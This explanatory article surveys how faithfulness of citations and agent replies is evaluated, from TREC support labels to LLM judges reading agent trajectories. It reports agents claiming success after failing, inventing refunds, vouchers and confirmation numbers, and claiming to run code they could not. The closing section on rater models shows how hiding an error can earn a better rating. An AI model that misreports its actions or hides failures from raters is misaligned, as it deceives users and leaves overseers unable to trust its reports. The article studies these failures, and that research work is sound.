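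Thakur and colleagues studied how well people and GPT-4o agreed on whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. They used 45 systems' answers to 36 queries, and NIST assessors labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from its cited passage. The assessors labelled the answers to 22 queries without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label for each sentence and could keep or change it.

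The kappas below are not in the study but follow from its published counts.

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o more generous | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4o stricter | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4o "full", assessor "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Seeing GPT-4o's label may have made the assessors more likely to agree with it. One-step disagreements between them fell from about 37% of pairs to 20%, but cases where GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support did not become rarer. This is what one would expect if assessors overruled GPT-4o when it was plainly wrong and accepted its label when the choice was close.

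The higher agreement doesn't prove that the label swayed assessors, because the two conditions used different queries, and the second set may have been easier. Being swayed by the label wouldn't necessarily be bad, either. An assessor who has overlooked a sentence in the middle of a passage may find it on a second look, prompted by GPT-4o's "full support". But the label could also lead them to drop a correct objection, much as GPT-4's suggestions led the short-story raters to raise false alarms. Both effects would raise agreement, so researchers would need the same pairs labelled under both conditions, plus a reliable answer key, to tell them apart.

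Thakur and colleagues did have another person relabel 537 of the disagreements from scratch. The independent person matched GPT-4o more often than the original assessor:

| Disagreements from | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch condition | 51% | 31% |
| Label-shown condition | 52% | 37% |

The researchers take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people, which goes somewhat too far. The independent person's kappa with GPT-4o was below 0.3 in both conditions, and one more reader's judgments can't establish which labels are correct. The recheck also covered only disagreements, so it couldn't find errors that GPT-4o and the assessor shared, including any wrong labels that assessors accepted because GPT-4o had suggested them. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o more than the independent person did, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch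 disagreements, but two language models may well make the same mistakes.

Some of the assessors' errors are hard to dispute. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, gives examples from a query about Taylor Swift's relationships. One passage gives Swift's and Joe Jonas's ages as 19 and calls their romance age-appropriate, but an assessor found no support in it for a sentence that said the same. Another sentence said that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The passage didn't support it, but the assessor chose "full support", perhaps from memory. GPT-4o judged both sentences correctly. It typically erred by ignoring the end of a sentence or by giving partial credit when the passage merely shared a theme with the sentence.

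### What the support scores measure

TREC turns the labels into two scores, based on measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang introduced in 2023 to audit commercial search engines. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is that sum divided by the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that fully supports it, the second has a citation that partly supports it, and the third has no citation. The answer's weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

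A system that cites only when it has high confidence will score well on precision and poorly on recall. One 2024 system built on GPT-4o scored 0.70 on precision and 0.45 on recall. Neither score measures whether uncited sentences are faithful, because such sentences count as unsupported even if the system retrieved a passage that supports them.

Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first. Judging all of them would have meant covering fewer queries. In the Swift answer, a sentence about her relationship with John Mayer cites three passages. The assessor and GPT-4o both found partial support in the first, but neither could check whether the other two supplied the rest. A system that spreads its evidence over several passages will therefore score lower than it should.

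The following year's track used longer questions meant to resemble the tasks given to deep-research tools, which search repeatedly and write up what they find. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports support scores for 17 of these questions, again based on the first cited passage. The best run scored 0.84 on weighted recall, and the median run scored about 0.42. On this measure, a typical system's citations left more than half of the content unsupported, although some of the missing support may have been in passages that nobody judged.

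Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, label the same answers. It ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors did, and the researchers call it a reliable surrogate for that purpose. But it scored nearly every run higher than the assessors did. It gave the top run 0.95, and it gave 0.68 to a run that the assessors had scored at 0.41. A team could use such a judge to choose between two systems, but would get a misleading estimate of how many of a system's citations are sound.

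The run with the best support was also one of the least useful. In a separate evaluation on 22 questions, assessors checked how many essential facts each answer contained and how many parts of the question it covered:

| Run | Support (weighted recall) | Essential facts included | Parts of the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 6% | 16% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 39% | 70% |

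The first run's name suggests that it did not use a language model. Text copied from a passage is easy to support, whether or not it answers the question. Similarly, in earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues on news summaries, a system that only copied sentences scored 99.4% for support. Choosing a system by its support score alone therefore risks choosing one whose output contains very little information.

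### Removing a citation and asking where it belongs

Most of these protocols show the evaluator a claim with its source and ask whether they match. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, instead used a method they call citation masking and recovery. They had language models explain why 100 political claims were true or false, citing numbered evidence passages. They then deleted one passage's citation from the explanation and asked people which sentences should cite that passage. If the model had cited the passage in the right place, a reader should be able to put the citation back.

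The annotators saw the claim, the verdict, all the selected evidence, the chosen passage and the whole explanation. Five crowdworkers worked on each explanation, and any number of sentences could be correct, including none. The score is the F1 between the sentences they picked and those that originally carried the citation. GPT-4's explanations scored highest, at 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected its own.

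Xing and colleagues wanted evaluators to read each sentence in context, because a sentence such as "This increased visibility helps scammers" means little alone. Their automated tests suggest that context matters. GPT-4 and five other language models read the full explanation, and their choices agreed with people's at alphas of 0.51 to 0.65. Two older models trained for natural language inference compared the passage with one isolated sentence at a time and reached only 0.29 and 0.34. The difference can't all be attributed to context, since the two groups were also different kinds of model. Testing the language models on isolated sentences would have shown how much context contributed.

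The results varied widely with the choice of judge. Xing and colleagues counted an explanation as fully attributed if every citation could be recovered with an F1 of at least 0.6. Of the same set of GPT-4 explanations of human-selected evidence, 31% passed with GPT-4 as the judge, 66% with GPT-3.5 and 19% with Mistral 7B.

The method can also give a high score to an unfaithful reply, because it tests whether a reader can tell which passage a sentence is about, not whether the passage supports the sentence. If the kettle assistant says that the parcel came on 9 June and cites an order record that gives the date as 2 June, any reader could put the missing citation back, and the reply would get a perfect score. The method can also penalise sound citations, because when two passages contain the same fact, a reader may reasonably attach the missing citation to a sentence where the model had cited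 the other passage.

The table compares the protocols. The 2021 and 2024 scores are only of historical interest. So are the 2025 masking scores, because the explanations came from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Protocol | What the evaluator sees | Labels | Who labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS (2021) | The output and conversation, then a sentence, passage, article or table | Understandable or not; fully supported or not | Five trained raters | 92.4% on Wizard of Wikipedia |
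| TREC 2024 | One sentence and its first cited passage | Full, partial or no support | NIST assessors; GPT-4o | 0.79 (weighted precision) |
| Citation masking (2025) | The whole explanation with one citation removed, and all its evidence | Which sentences should cite the passage | Five crowdworkers; language models | 0.74 (F1, crowdworkers) |
| TREC 2025 | One sentence and its first cited passage | Full, partial or no support | NIST assessors; GPT-OSS 120B | 0.84 (assessors); 0.95 (GPT-OSS) |

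These numbers cannot be compared across rows because a sentence with one unsupported detail fails outright under AIS, receives half a point at TREC, and may lose nothing under citation masking.

### Do people reward citations they haven't checked?

Raters in these studies had to read the source, but ordinary users don't have to, and a citation may impress them whether or not it supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues built Search Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models with web search the same question and vote for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025.

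People tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another, the coefficient for citations was 0.209. An increase of one unit in the normalised difference in citations would therefore turn an even contest into roughly 55 to 45. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

The researchers then used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

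People may well count citations without opening them, but the data consist of votes, conversations and system logs, not clicks, and Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Models that search more widely cite more pages and may also write better answers, so users could be voting for the answers rather than the citations. A cleaner test would show people the same answer with either its real citations or irrelevant ones, and record which links they open.

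In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers compare answers based on the scientific literature, votes were much more weakly linked to the number of citations, and users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. Each standard deviation of extra citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. They found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from a second dataset, ResearchQA.

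These voters were researchers with access to the cited papers, so they were better placed than most people to notice a poor citation. But they may not have read the papers, and some of their preferences didn't require it. In ResearchQA, people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, which anyone can spot without opening a paper. Experts may also be swayed by the number of citations. On another research platform, *OmniScientist* (2025), answers with more citations consistently did better in the voting, even when they barely discussed the works they cited.

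Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four open-weight LLM judges. They prompted the judges to assess accuracy and "appropriate use of citations" but did not include the cited sources. The judges favoured variety much more than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation on the SciArena data. They differed on the number of citations, and one judge, Skywork, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points. Without the sources, the judges couldn't check whether the citations were right, so their preferences are weak evidence about attribution.

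### Pages that change, vanish or sit behind a paywall

TREC uses a fixed collection of about 113.5 million passages, so the system and the assessor read the same text, and another assessor could read it again years later. This avoids a large problem with citing the live web, where a page may change or disappear before an assessor reads it.

Suppose the kettle shop cuts its returns period from 90 days to 30 the week after the assistant answers. An evaluator who follows the link will find that the policy contradicts the reply, although the reply was faithful to the policy the assistant read. An unfaithful claim can also become a supported one if the shop later corrects its page. The right source for judging faithfulness is the version the model had, though the current page matters more to a customer deciding what to do today.

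A paywall can create the same mismatch even if the page hasn't changed. A search tool may give the model the full article or a short extract, while the evaluator sees only the headline and two paragraphs. The evaluator might then mark a claim as unsupported only because the supporting text is behind the paywall. A deleted page is simpler because the evaluator knows the source can't be checked.

The way a team counts such cases can move the result a long way. Say an audit covers 100 citations, 20 of them can't be opened, and 64 of the other 80 support their claims:

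| Treatment of the 20 unopened citations | Share supported |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 64% |
| Leave out | 80% |
| Count as passes | 84% |

AIS leaves out the items that raters flag, which is reasonable when there are few of them and the faults are random. On Wizard of Wikipedia, raters flagged 4% to 8.5% of each system's replies. Unavailable web pages are less likely to be a random sample. News sites and social networks often block automated readers or require an account, so an audit that drops unavailable pages mostly covers citations to open sites. Miroyan and colleagues limited their citation check to about 800 conversations, partly because the pages were hard to collect and partly because of the cost of the model calls.

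Teams that run their own systems can avoid most of this by saving the text the search tool returned, along with the URL and retrieval time. An outside auditor usually has only the link, and can at most fetch the page soon after the answer appears, keep a copy, and report unopened citations separately instead of counting them as "no support".

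## Tool outputs and the record of an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. Its trajectory is the step-by-step record of its tool calls, their results and its final reply. Much of what an agent tells a customer is about events in this record, which the customer can't see.

Suppose the kettle customer asks for her money back and the assistant replies, "I've registered your return and refunded your card." The reply would read the same if the refund call had failed or the assistant had never made one. She would then probably stop chasing the refund, and the shop might not notice it was missing, because the case looks closed.

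*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) gives an example from industrial maintenance. A user asked a team of agents whether a chiller's water flow had shown any anomalies in a particular week. The anomaly detection tool returned an empty result. The agent that wrote the summary then told the user, "Yes, anomalies were detected," and nothing in its answer suggested that the check had failed.

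### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk to test which faults judges can detect. A script handles each refund request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. The tools don't enforce this procedure, so the refund tool will pay out even if nobody has checked eligibility.

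The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. A program made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it, so the tool results came from the simulation. Every label is therefore exact, and no human annotator had to decide what counted as a fault.

Two of the judges used the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B. One received only the customer's request and the final reply, with instructions to judge whether the reply resolved the request. The other received the whole trajectory, with instructions to check each step. Both prompts also included the shop's procedure and a list of possible faults.

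| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply only: recall | Reply only: paired discrimination | Every step: recall | Every step: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
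| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

For the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge receives the same input as for the correct run, which explains the zeros. Its recall on these faults still looks like moderate skill and seems to vary with the type of fault. The variation arises because the judge tends to flag runs involving refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, 10 of the 16 about orders already refunded, and none of the other 50. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only where a refund is due, so the judge flagged runs with these faults more often.

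In October Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model on a newer version of its serving software. The judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, and its recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Its paired discrimination was zero both times, although the drop in recall alone would have suggested that the judge had become much worse.

Separating serious faults from harmless ones doesn't fix the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as an incorrect refund, and 45% of those that didn't. These rates overstate its ability to find the errors that matter, because it also flagged correct versions. After subtracting those flags, the figures are +0.39 and +0.05. All of the +0.39 comes from runs that stopped early, where the reply itself had changed to "I am looking into this and will get back to you."

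The reply-only judge also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, while the step-checking judge flagged none. False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because most real conversations are sound. If 5% of conversations were faulty, with the same mix of faults, 1,000 conversations would produce roughly these results:

| Judge | Faulty flagged (of 50) | Sound flagged (of 950) | Precision |
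|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 31 | 314 | 0.09 |
| Every step, as measured | 43 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Every step, at the highest plausible false-alarm rate | 43 | 34 | 0.55 |

Flagging conversations at random would give a precision of 0.05, so the reply-only judge is barely better. The last row is included because the step-checking judge could still raise false alarms, even though it raised none in 100 correct runs. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate goes up to 3.6%.

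### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two judges differed in both their instructions and their access to the context, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from access. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations of instructions and access in one session, adding 41 correct runs so that every faulty run had a correct version in the set.

| Judge sees | Instruction | False alarms | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, invented promises |
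|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.26 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.18 |

The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200 that got different verdicts, probably because the software doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Telling a judge to check steps it can't see did not improve its verdicts on these faults.

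When judges could see the steps, the instruction made a real difference. The judge that had the whole trajectory but assessed only the reply caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 invented product codes, and only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Missing the repeated lookups was reasonable given its instructions, since they give little reason to object to the reply. For someone who only wants to know whether the reply is faithful, +0.69 may be no worse than +1.00, because some of the missed faults are breaches of procedure that the reply doesn't misreport.

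### Invented promises that the judge read and accepted

The invented promises are the clearest faithfulness errors in the test, but access to the trajectory barely helped judges detect them. Each faulty reply ended with one of four made-up sentences, about a replacement already on its way, a cancelled subscription, a €10 voucher or a courier collection. Paired discrimination was +0.16 for the original reply-only judge and +0.18 for the step-checking judge.

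Even the +0.18 overstates the step-checking judge's ability. It flagged the voucher all eight times but flagged the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge checked all six steps and concluded, with 0.92 confidence, that the agent had followed the procedure correctly. Under the judge's prompt, a reply could assert only what the tool results supported. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the invented content and accepted it.

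Asking the judge to focus on the reply raised discrimination to +0.26, but the increase could be due to chance. Mohammadi didn't test a separate step that checks each claim in the reply against the tool results. That would be the natural thing to try, because checking claims one at a time helped GPT-4 find errors in summaries of short stories.

The judge did flag all 75 runs in which the agent refunded the full price but the reply stated a smaller, authorised amount. These replies were also unfaithful, but the wrong refund was visible in the agent's steps, so the judge could have flagged it without comparing it with the reply.

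These results come from one simulated environment and two small models. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also given every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its recall was 99%, but it couldn't distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones. Taking a majority vote over three samples from the 14B model required three times as much inference without a measurable gain, because none of the three samples flagged a problem for most of the missed promises. A larger current model might well detect the promises.

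The planted faults are also tidier than real ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all cases of stopping early. The results looked very different:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (of 13) | Other runs flagged (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 11 | 18 |
| Every step | 6 | 4 |

Recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and by 38 for the step-checking judge. With only 13 faults, the difference between the judges means little, and the checker can't detect every type of fault. But the step-checking judge's large advantage on planted faults didn't appear here, probably because stopping early changes the reply. In all seven faulty runs that the step-checking judge passed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing more, and wrote a reply that read as though it had resolved the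 case.

### Agents that report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens with stronger agents, using 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program had already compared each run's final state with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs had failed.

In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. In 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over, and the rest were ambiguous. About one in ten of all airline and retail runs ended with a false claim of success. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to produce written arguments that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. In the telecom tasks, where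 the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was only 3%. Advani treats the possible effect of independent checks as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks allowed them.

An agent can wrongly claim success and still report its actions faithfully. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong card and accurately reports the refund has failed the task, but its report matches its tool results. Advani's false-success labels come from phrases such as "successfully" in the closing message of a failed run. People agreed with 92 of the 100 labels they checked, so most of the labels are probably correct.

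LLM judges were poor at spotting these runs even with the full trajectory. Advani tested five judges with several prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score with the agent's closing message removed, and scored 0.58 with it included. Adding the task's actual requirements gave 0.63, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Advani found that judges took confident wording as a sign of completion, regardless of what the agent had done. Hiding the agent's account might therefore help a judge, but the test set had only about 200 relevant runs, so the improvement could be noise.

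A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a team reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the classifier learns which wording tends to go with failure in a particular setting, much as the hypothesis-only models did, and doesn't check any claim against a tool result. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.70 or below.

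These judges' poor performance does not contradict Mohammadi's results, because the tasks were very different. Mohammadi's judge had a written procedure and a short run in which a single step violated it. Advani's judges had to decide whether a long conversation had ended in the right state, which meant working out what that state should have been.

Models also claim to have taken actions that they had no means of taking. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 said it had run code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. An evaluator could catch that claim with just a list of the model's tools, but when the model does have the relevant tool, the evaluator needs the record of its calls to check whether the model used it as claimed.

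### Successful runs with unfaithful replies

An agent can also reach the correct final state after telling the user something wrong. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A GPT-5 judge received the policy, the task's correct answer and the full transcript, and compared the agent's statements with its tool outputs, its actions and the policy. The table gives the share of runs that passed each comparison, with retail first and airline second.

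| Check | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports tool results accurately | 97%, 99% | 91%, 91% | 59%, 45% |
| Claims match the actions taken | 99%, 93% | 97%, 96% | 93%, 79% |
| States the policy accurately | 83%, 88% | 80%, 81% | 66%, 49% |

These measure faithfulness to each kind of context almost directly. GPT-5 and Kimi reported tool results more reliably than they described the policy. Mistral invented prices, flight details and confirmation numbers. GPT-5's typical execution error was to promise an action after the customer confirmed it and then never make the tool call.

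Depending on the model and task, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes had at least one violation. Violations also included breaking the policy, ignoring the user's preferences and leaving questions unanswered. Excluding runs with violations changed the models' ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi in 61%, but only 16% of Mistral's runs were both successful and free of violations, compared with 27% of Kimi's.

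Cao and colleagues checked 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and confirmed 89%. They also read all 131 of the airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 94%. Its flags were far more accurate than those of Advani's judges, though it had more material and narrower questions. Reading only the flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also assessing its own runs, and some judges favour their own outputs.

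Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, lists the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The higher rate suggests that the test used situations that invite dishonesty, so neither figure is likely to describe everyday use.

### What judges see in benchmarks for agents

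Researchers have also built benchmarks for hallucinations and failures in trajectories, and the material they give judges varies considerably between benchmarks. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask models to find the step that caused a wrong answer in 693 runs. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test legal agents on 3,414 questions. Badave and colleagues audit 225 runs on industrial maintenance tasks. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let some of their judges inspect the files, databases or web pages involved.

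| Benchmark | What the judge sees | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu | The trajectory | GPT-5 labels 70.6% of runs correctly; the best model finds the faulty step 41.1% of the time |
| LexAgentHallu | The trajectory and a checklist that experts verified | The judge finds hallucinations in 89% to 99% of each agent's runs |
| Industrial audit | The question, an expected answer, the agent's reasoning and its reply | The judge agrees with human reviewers on 78.6% of runs |
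| AJ-Bench | The trajectory, with or without access to the environment | F1 of 72.4 and 77.3 with access; 59.0 and 64.5 without |

The results aren't comparable across rows, and several look better or worse than they are. The industrial judge caught 141 of the 153 runs that reviewers considered hallucinated, but the published figures imply that it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Badave and colleagues found that it sometimes flagged agents for hallucinating when they were only reporting a tool failure, which penalises honesty.

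The industrial judge's prompt has no separate place for tool results. The judge missed 14 of the 17 runs in which reviewers found a reference to something that didn't exist in the earlier steps. Missing tool results could explain this, but so could the difficulty of tracking references over many steps. The researchers didn't test the judge with more context, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

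The judges in AgentHallu performed poorly even though they were given the tool results. Labeling every run as hallucinated would be correct 64% of the time, not far below GPT-5's accuracy. Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. Five leading proprietary models found the responsible step in 11.6% of those cases on average, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. This category includes failing to call a necessary tool, so the evidence is sometimes a call missing from the record. GPT-5 also did worse on longer runs, locating 40.3% of faulty steps in runs of up to five steps and 23.9% in runs of eleven or more.

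Judges would probably score higher on ordinary runs than they did on AgentHallu. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four LLM judges fully agreed, then tested two of those judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the remaining runs. They also counted a run as hallucinated if its final answer was wrong, which measures correctness more than faithfulness.

LexAgentHallu also mixes the two. Its 27 types of error include misreading a tool's output, but also citing a law that doesn't exist and naming the wrong court. Zhou and colleagues split the judging into seven prompts, each covering one family of errors. They kept only closed questions, such as multiple-choice, that six other models had failed on every attempt, which partly explains why nearly every run contained a hallucination. The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5.4 made an error in planning, memory or tool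 use in 46% of runs in one agent framework and 67% in another.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

A trajectory records what the tools returned, which may not be enough to establish what happened. If an agent edits a presentation by clicking and typing, the trajectory is a list of actions and screenshots. An evaluator can check more directly whether the right title changed by opening the finished file.

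For tasks involving files, databases and office documents, Shi and colleagues replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state, then gave the judge tools to explore it. For search tasks, the judge could search the web. This access raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gains varied a lot by task. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on presentations but by less than 2 on databases, perhaps because a database agent's record already contains most of the relevant results as text.

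Shi and colleagues conclude that judges with access consistently outperform the best judges without it. That holds for DeepSeek, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without access, higher than GPT-5 mini scored with it. The main comparison didn't include Gemini 3 Pro with access, so it doesn't show how much a stronger judge would gain. Allowing more rounds of interaction helped DeepSeek in the task types where the researchers tried it, but more reasoning didn't reliably help either model.

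Evaluators who can access the environment still need the saved tool results, because a database, like a cited web page, can change after the agent reads it. If an assistant repeats a wrong delivery date from a shop's database and the shop later corrects it, the saved result will still show that the error came from the database, so retraining the model won't fix it.

Some systems run a check like this before the agent can finish. In *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model keeps a summary of what the environment has shown, leaving out the agent's own unverified reasoning. If the summary doesn't support a final answer, the separate model rejects it and the agent has to keep working. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the separate model rejected 55.7% of final answers on GAIA, a set of research-style questions, and 20.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs.

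The rejections barely changed the share of tasks that Opus solved, which rose by 1.0 point on GAIA and fell by 0.3 points on SWE-bench, partly because an unsupported answer can still be correct. Vohra and colleagues looked at GAIA tasks that the agent failed after the checker intervened but that an agent without the checker solved. Only 20% of the unchecked agent's correct answers in those cases rested on evidence it had gathered. The benchmark gives full marks for a lucky guess, so an agent gets no extra credit for finding the evidence first.

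## Training models on ratings given without the context

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better output from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as estimating an objective from data and then optimising it. An error in the estimate can do more harm than the same error in a test, because training steers the model towards outputs that score higher than they should, which researchers call reward hacking.

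Suppose raters who can't see the context give a kettle shop's assistant the same rating for "I've refunded your card" whether or not the refund went through. Training on those ratings doesn't reward the assistant for checking. If raters also give lower ratings to "The refund failed, so I've passed this to a colleague", training rewards the assistant for leaving out the failure.

### What the rater thinks happened

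Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. Let s be everything that happened, such as all of an agent's commands and their results, and let G(s) be what it is worth by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only a view of it, O(s), which might be a log with some errors missing. They form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence of events s′ that could lie behind that view. The observed return is the average value under that belief:

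G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every possible s′

A rater comparing two views usually prefers the one with the higher G_obs, and does so more reliably as the gap grows. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so the reward model learns G_obs instead of G.

The rater can err in either direction:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
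- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy is a model's way of choosing actions. Its true value J is the average of G over everything it does, and its apparent value J_obs is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because it misleads the rater more.
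- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. It gives the rater a fairer picture but does a worse job.

The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater and doesn't require intent.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view. It compares a policy that is optimal for the ratings but not truly optimal with one that is truly optimal but not optimal for the ratings, and shows that the first must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average E⁺ minus average E⁻ equals J_obs minus J. The first policy has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so this difference is larger for it, which requires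 a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻ or both.

### When hiding an error pays

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them, and the rater reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater minds the concealment.

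A log that reports the drivers and says nothing about CUDA has two explanations. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent hid it, for a total of −4 − r. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability of h, the silent log looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding a failure gets a better rating than showing it whenever h, the rater's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, showing the error gets the better rating only if h is above 83%. With r = 5, the threshold drops to 50%. The chance that CUDA installs successfully doesn't affect this threshold, because discarding errors changes the log only after a failure.

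That chance does affect what the agent should do. The table uses r = 1:

| Chance of success | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
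| 10% | Tries CUDA, errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the agent should try to install it and leave any errors visible. A rater with h = 0.5 rewards hiding the errors and overestimates the value of doing so by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. At h = 0.9, the rater is suspicious enough that training selects the policy of leaving errors visible.

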